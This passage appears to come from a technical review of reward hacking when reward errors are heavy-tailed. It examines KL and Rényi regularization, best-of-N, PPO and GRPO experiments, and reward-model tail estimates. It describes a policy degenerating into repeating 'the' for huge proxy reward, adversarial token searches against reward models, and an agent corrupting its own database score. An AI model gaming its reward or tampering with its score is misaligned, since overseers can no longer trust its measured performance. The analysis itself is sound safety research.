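The utility V came from a normal distribution or from a Student's t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 2. The error X was normal, lognormal, Student's t with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom, or Lévy (which has tail index 1/2 and an infinite mean). Except in the Lévy case, X was scaled to a standard deviation of 1 so that utility accounted for most of the variation in U.

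With normal error, average V rose steadily with N. With lognormal or Student error, it rose and then fell. In five of those six combinations, the decline began at an N of about 100 or 1,000. With Lévy error, V never rose significantly above zero.

In the sixth combination, V and X had Student t-distributions with 10 and 5 degrees of freedom, respectively. Kwa and colleagues report a peak at N of about 100,000 followed by a decline, although their stated range for N ends at 65,536.

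A rough calculation shows where the decline begins. For normal V, the largest of N values averages 5.0 at N = 100, 6.5 at N = 1,000 and 7.7 at N = 10,000. If X has 3 degrees of freedom, the chance that at least one of the N errors exceeds that average is about 15%, 53% and 99% respectively. The selected output is therefore usually one with high V when N is below a few hundred, and one with a large error when N is above a few thousand.

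This experiment supports Theorem 5, which concerns selecting outputs above a threshold, and not the KL result. The KL divergence of best-of-N from the base policy is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, a bound that Zhang and colleagues also use. Here the divergence equals the bound because the rewards have no ties, so it grows with N, from 3.6 nats at N = 100 to 10.1 nats at N = 65,536.

Best-of-N offers a direct way to build a low-KL policy. A developer could use it for a random one in a thousand outputs and sample the rest from the base policy. With N = 65,536, convexity limits the KL divergence to about 0.01 nats. If U is Pareto with α = 3, the largest of the N rewards averages 55, but expected proxy reward rises by only 0.05. A noticeable gain would take far more samples.

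### Training on the word "the"

In their other experiment, Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B, a small open language model, with PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm. A reward model based on Pythia 1B served as the true utility, and they added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how many times the word "the" appeared in the response. The software adjusted the KL penalty during training towards a target of 0.5. Responses had at most 256 tokens, and the researchers did not clip the rewards.

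Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with unusually many "the"s. Later it produced responses that were mostly "the", and the proxy reward exceeded 10⁹.

The paper doesn't give the formula for the error, but word counts can easily produce a heavy tail. If the count k were roughly Poisson, an error of e^k would have a tail heavier than any exponential, though lighter than any power law. This error would reach 10⁹ at 21 uses of the word.

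The run shows that training can reach outputs that the base policy would never produce. If the base model wrote "the" 5% of the time, independently at each token, a response of 256 "the"s would have a probability of about 10⁻³³³. Training can still reach that response gradually, because a response with a few extra "the"s already scores higher, and each increase makes the next one easier to find.

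This route takes a lot of KL divergence. In the same simple model, writing "the" 10% of the time requires 5.3 nats over the whole response, and writing it half the time requires 213. If the late responses that Kwa and colleagues print are typical, the final policy was far from the base policy. They don't report its divergence, or whether the target of 0.5 applied to each token or to the whole response. A target of 0.5 nats per token would allow 128 nats over 256 tokens.

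Kwa and colleagues also don't plot true utility. The late responses are plainly bad, so utility probably fell, but we can't tell whether it returned to its base value or dropped below it. The run therefore shows that an automatically adjusted KL penalty can fail to prevent severe reward hacking when the error is heavy-tailed and easy to approach, but it doesn't show the vanishing KL divergence of Theorem 1. Kwa and colleagues add that the outcome depends on the settings, and that clipping the reward would have prevented the reward hacking.

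### Making a learned reward heavier-tailed

Zhang and colleagues ran more systematic tests, varying the tail of the reward and comparing KL with Rényi regularization. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on dialogues. A 0.5-billion-parameter reward model supplied the proxy reward. A stronger model, trained on much more data, supplied a "gold" reward, which they used only for evaluation.

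They trained with GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares several responses to the same prompt, for up to 1,500 steps. Every ten steps they evaluated the policy on 128 held-out prompts. All runs used a penalty coefficient of β = 1, and the Rényi order varied between runs from 1 (KL) to 10.

The experiments thickened the tail by raising the absolute value of each proxy reward to a power κ of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses while stretching the extremes. If the original reward r is roughly standard normal, the typical size of r⁸ is about 0.04. The largest of 40,000 values is around 90,000, far above the 34 we would expect from a Pareto reward with α = 3.

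Under KL regularization with a thickened tail, the gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the base policy, while the proxy reward generally kept rising. Under Rényi regularization, the gold reward was much steadier and usually rose before levelling off. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they instead thickened the tail by adding random noise from a heavy-tailed Weibull distribution.

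These results support the proposal, but they have other possible explanations. Raising rewards to a power also makes the high ones much larger. When κ = 8, a reward of 3 becomes 6,561 while β stays at 1, so the penalty is much weaker relative to the reward. Some of the collapse may be the ordinary effect of weak regularization. The comparison between divergences has a similar problem. The Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence between the same two policies, so with the same β it penalizes any given policy at least as heavily.

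The collapse also happened as the KL divergence grew, so it is closer to the familiar overoptimization of learned reward models than to the low-KL policies of Theorem 1.

Like the theory behind them, these experiments don't cover Pareto tails. Raising a normally distributed reward to the power κ gives a tail like e^(−x^θ) with θ = 2/κ, which is lighter than any power law. In best-of-N sampling, for example, the paper's bound on the reward grows like (ln N)^(1/θ), while the expected reward under a Pareto tail grows like N^(1/α).

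Sampling limits Rényi regularization too. For the policy in the α = 3 row of the first table, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 13.3 nats, compared with 0.01 for KL, so an exact penalty would strongly discourage that policy. But if a batch contains no extreme outputs, the estimate from sampled probability ratios is again −0.0005 nats, so the penalty can discourage the policy only when such outputs are sampled.

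### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The Pythia rewards looked approximately normal. The Starling rewards included an outlier that might have indicated a heavy tail, but the Hill estimates discussed earlier were consistent with a light one.

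Random tokens are a poor substitute for a base policy, so they also had Llama 2 7B-chat generate 16,000 responses of at most 133 tokens for Starling to score. These rewards were also approximately normal, and their upper tail fell faster than an exponential. They concluded that Starling is probably light-tailed under a realistic base policy. Light-tailed rewards suggest that the errors are light-tailed but don't prove it, because heavy tails in V and X could cancel. They considered cancellation unlikely.

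A sample of 16,000 responses can rule out a very heavy tail but not a moderately heavy one. The top 1% contains 160 values, so by the earlier rule an estimate of 1/α has a standard error of about 0.08. That is small enough to distinguish α = 3 from an exponential tail, but too large to distinguish α = 10 from one.

Pooling responses to many prompts could also hide a heavy tail that occurs for only a few of them. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) measures the tail separately for each prompt and contrasts this with the pooled measurements of Kwa and colleagues.

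Sampling can't reach the most extreme outputs, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for them directly. They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method designed to find inputs that break a model's safety training. Here, it repeatedly replaced tokens to increase the reward. After 1,000 iterations, the best sequence had a reward of 2.24 and a log probability of −1,339.7 under Llama.

They then considered a policy that writes this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise follows Llama. Its KL divergence is

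0.01 × (1,339.7 + ln 0.01) = 13.35 nats,

and its expected reward is about 0.026 higher. (The printed formulas have the wrong signs. The totals are correct if the log probability enters as a positive cost and the base mean is −0.3329 rather than 0.3329.) For 13.35 nats, one could instead keep only the best 1 in 630,000 of Llama's own responses, which would raise the reward far more. To raise expected reward by 1 at a divergence of 0.01 nats, the sequence would need a reward of about 130,000.

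This is good evidence that the search didn't find an exploitable tail. It can't rule one out, because the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and only for one reward model.

Later papers haven't overturned their finding. Zhang and colleagues, in a version dated August 2026, still describe commonly used open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, but they report heavier tails when a policy is trained to attack a reward model. In this experiment, Qwen3-1.7B learned to produce tokens that a frozen 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model would score highly, training on 5,000 prompts with eight responses each. The reward model received the token IDs directly, without the prompt, so the policy could exploit patterns that make no sense as text.

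Under KL regularization, the rewards developed a longer upper tail than a normal distribution has. As divergence increased, the target reward kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. Rényi regularization reduced both effects.

This isn't evidence of a heavy tail in the theorem's sense. An exponential distribution also has a longer upper tail than a normal one, but it isn't heavy-tailed. More importantly, the tail is in the rewards of the trained policy's outputs, whereas Theorem 1 concerns the rewards of the base policy's outputs. An attack can turn a light-tailed reward distribution into a long-tailed one by making high-scoring outputs more common.

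"Tail index" can mean something else in this literature. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses rewards between 0 and 1 and applies the Hill estimator, separately for each prompt, to the reciprocal of the gap between each reward and 1. This reciprocal can have a Pareto tail even though the reward never exceeds 1. If its tail index is 2, for example, a response comes within 0.01 of the maximum reward about once in 10,000 samples. The index is useful for deciding how to choose among responses.

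### What current training methods change

Many training methods now limit the influence of extreme rewards, sometimes for unrelated reasons. For mathematics and programming, developers often replace a learned reward model with rules that check the final answer or run tests on the code. If a correct response earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, the earlier bound limits the proxy gain to √(KL/2), or about 0.07 when the KL divergence is 0.01 nats.

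Bounded rewards can still be wrong. Shang and colleagues point out that mathematical checkers usually ignore intermediate steps and can misread answers, and that code tests are always incomplete. A policy could earn the maximum reward entirely through such errors, but it would need a substantial KL divergence from the base policy to do so, unless the errors were already common under that policy.

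Clipping a learned reward has the same effect as a cap. Kwa and colleagues note that developers don't always clip rewards when they use PPO.

GRPO also limits outliers, because its standard form subtracts the average reward of the responses to a prompt and divides by their standard deviation. With a group of n responses, no normalized reward can exceed √(n − 1), which is 1.7 for a group of four and 2.6 for a group of eight. If the other three rewards in a group of four are close to zero, a reward of a million has no more influence than a reward of 1,000. If Zhang and colleagues used this standard form, their experiments tested a milder kind of heavy tail than the theorem assumes.

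Some methods also drop the KL penalty. Shang and colleagues describe it as optional in policy gradient training. The algorithm in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* has no explicit KL penalty and instead adjusts the reward to allow for possible errors. It uses the KL divergence only to measure how far the policy has drifted, which determines the size of the adjustment. In the paper's benchmark, the algorithm reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO and 1.20 for PPO.

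The theorem describes how KL regularization can fail, so it doesn't apply to training without a KL penalty or budget. Such training isn't safer, though, because if nothing else keeps the policy near the base policy, it can exploit reward errors at a large KL divergence, where even a light-tailed or bounded error can do harm.

The theorem's premises fit best when the reward comes from a measurement that has no fixed limit and can be very inaccurate, and when training uses the average reward without clipping or normalization. One example is an agent whose score is a number in a database that it can sometimes corrupt. Most corrupted entries might be slightly wrong and a few wrong by many orders of magnitude, while the real quality of the agent's work varies within ordinary limits. The agent's actions must also influence the size of the error.

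Trading profits are a less clear example because, if the developers want profit, both V and U have heavy tails.
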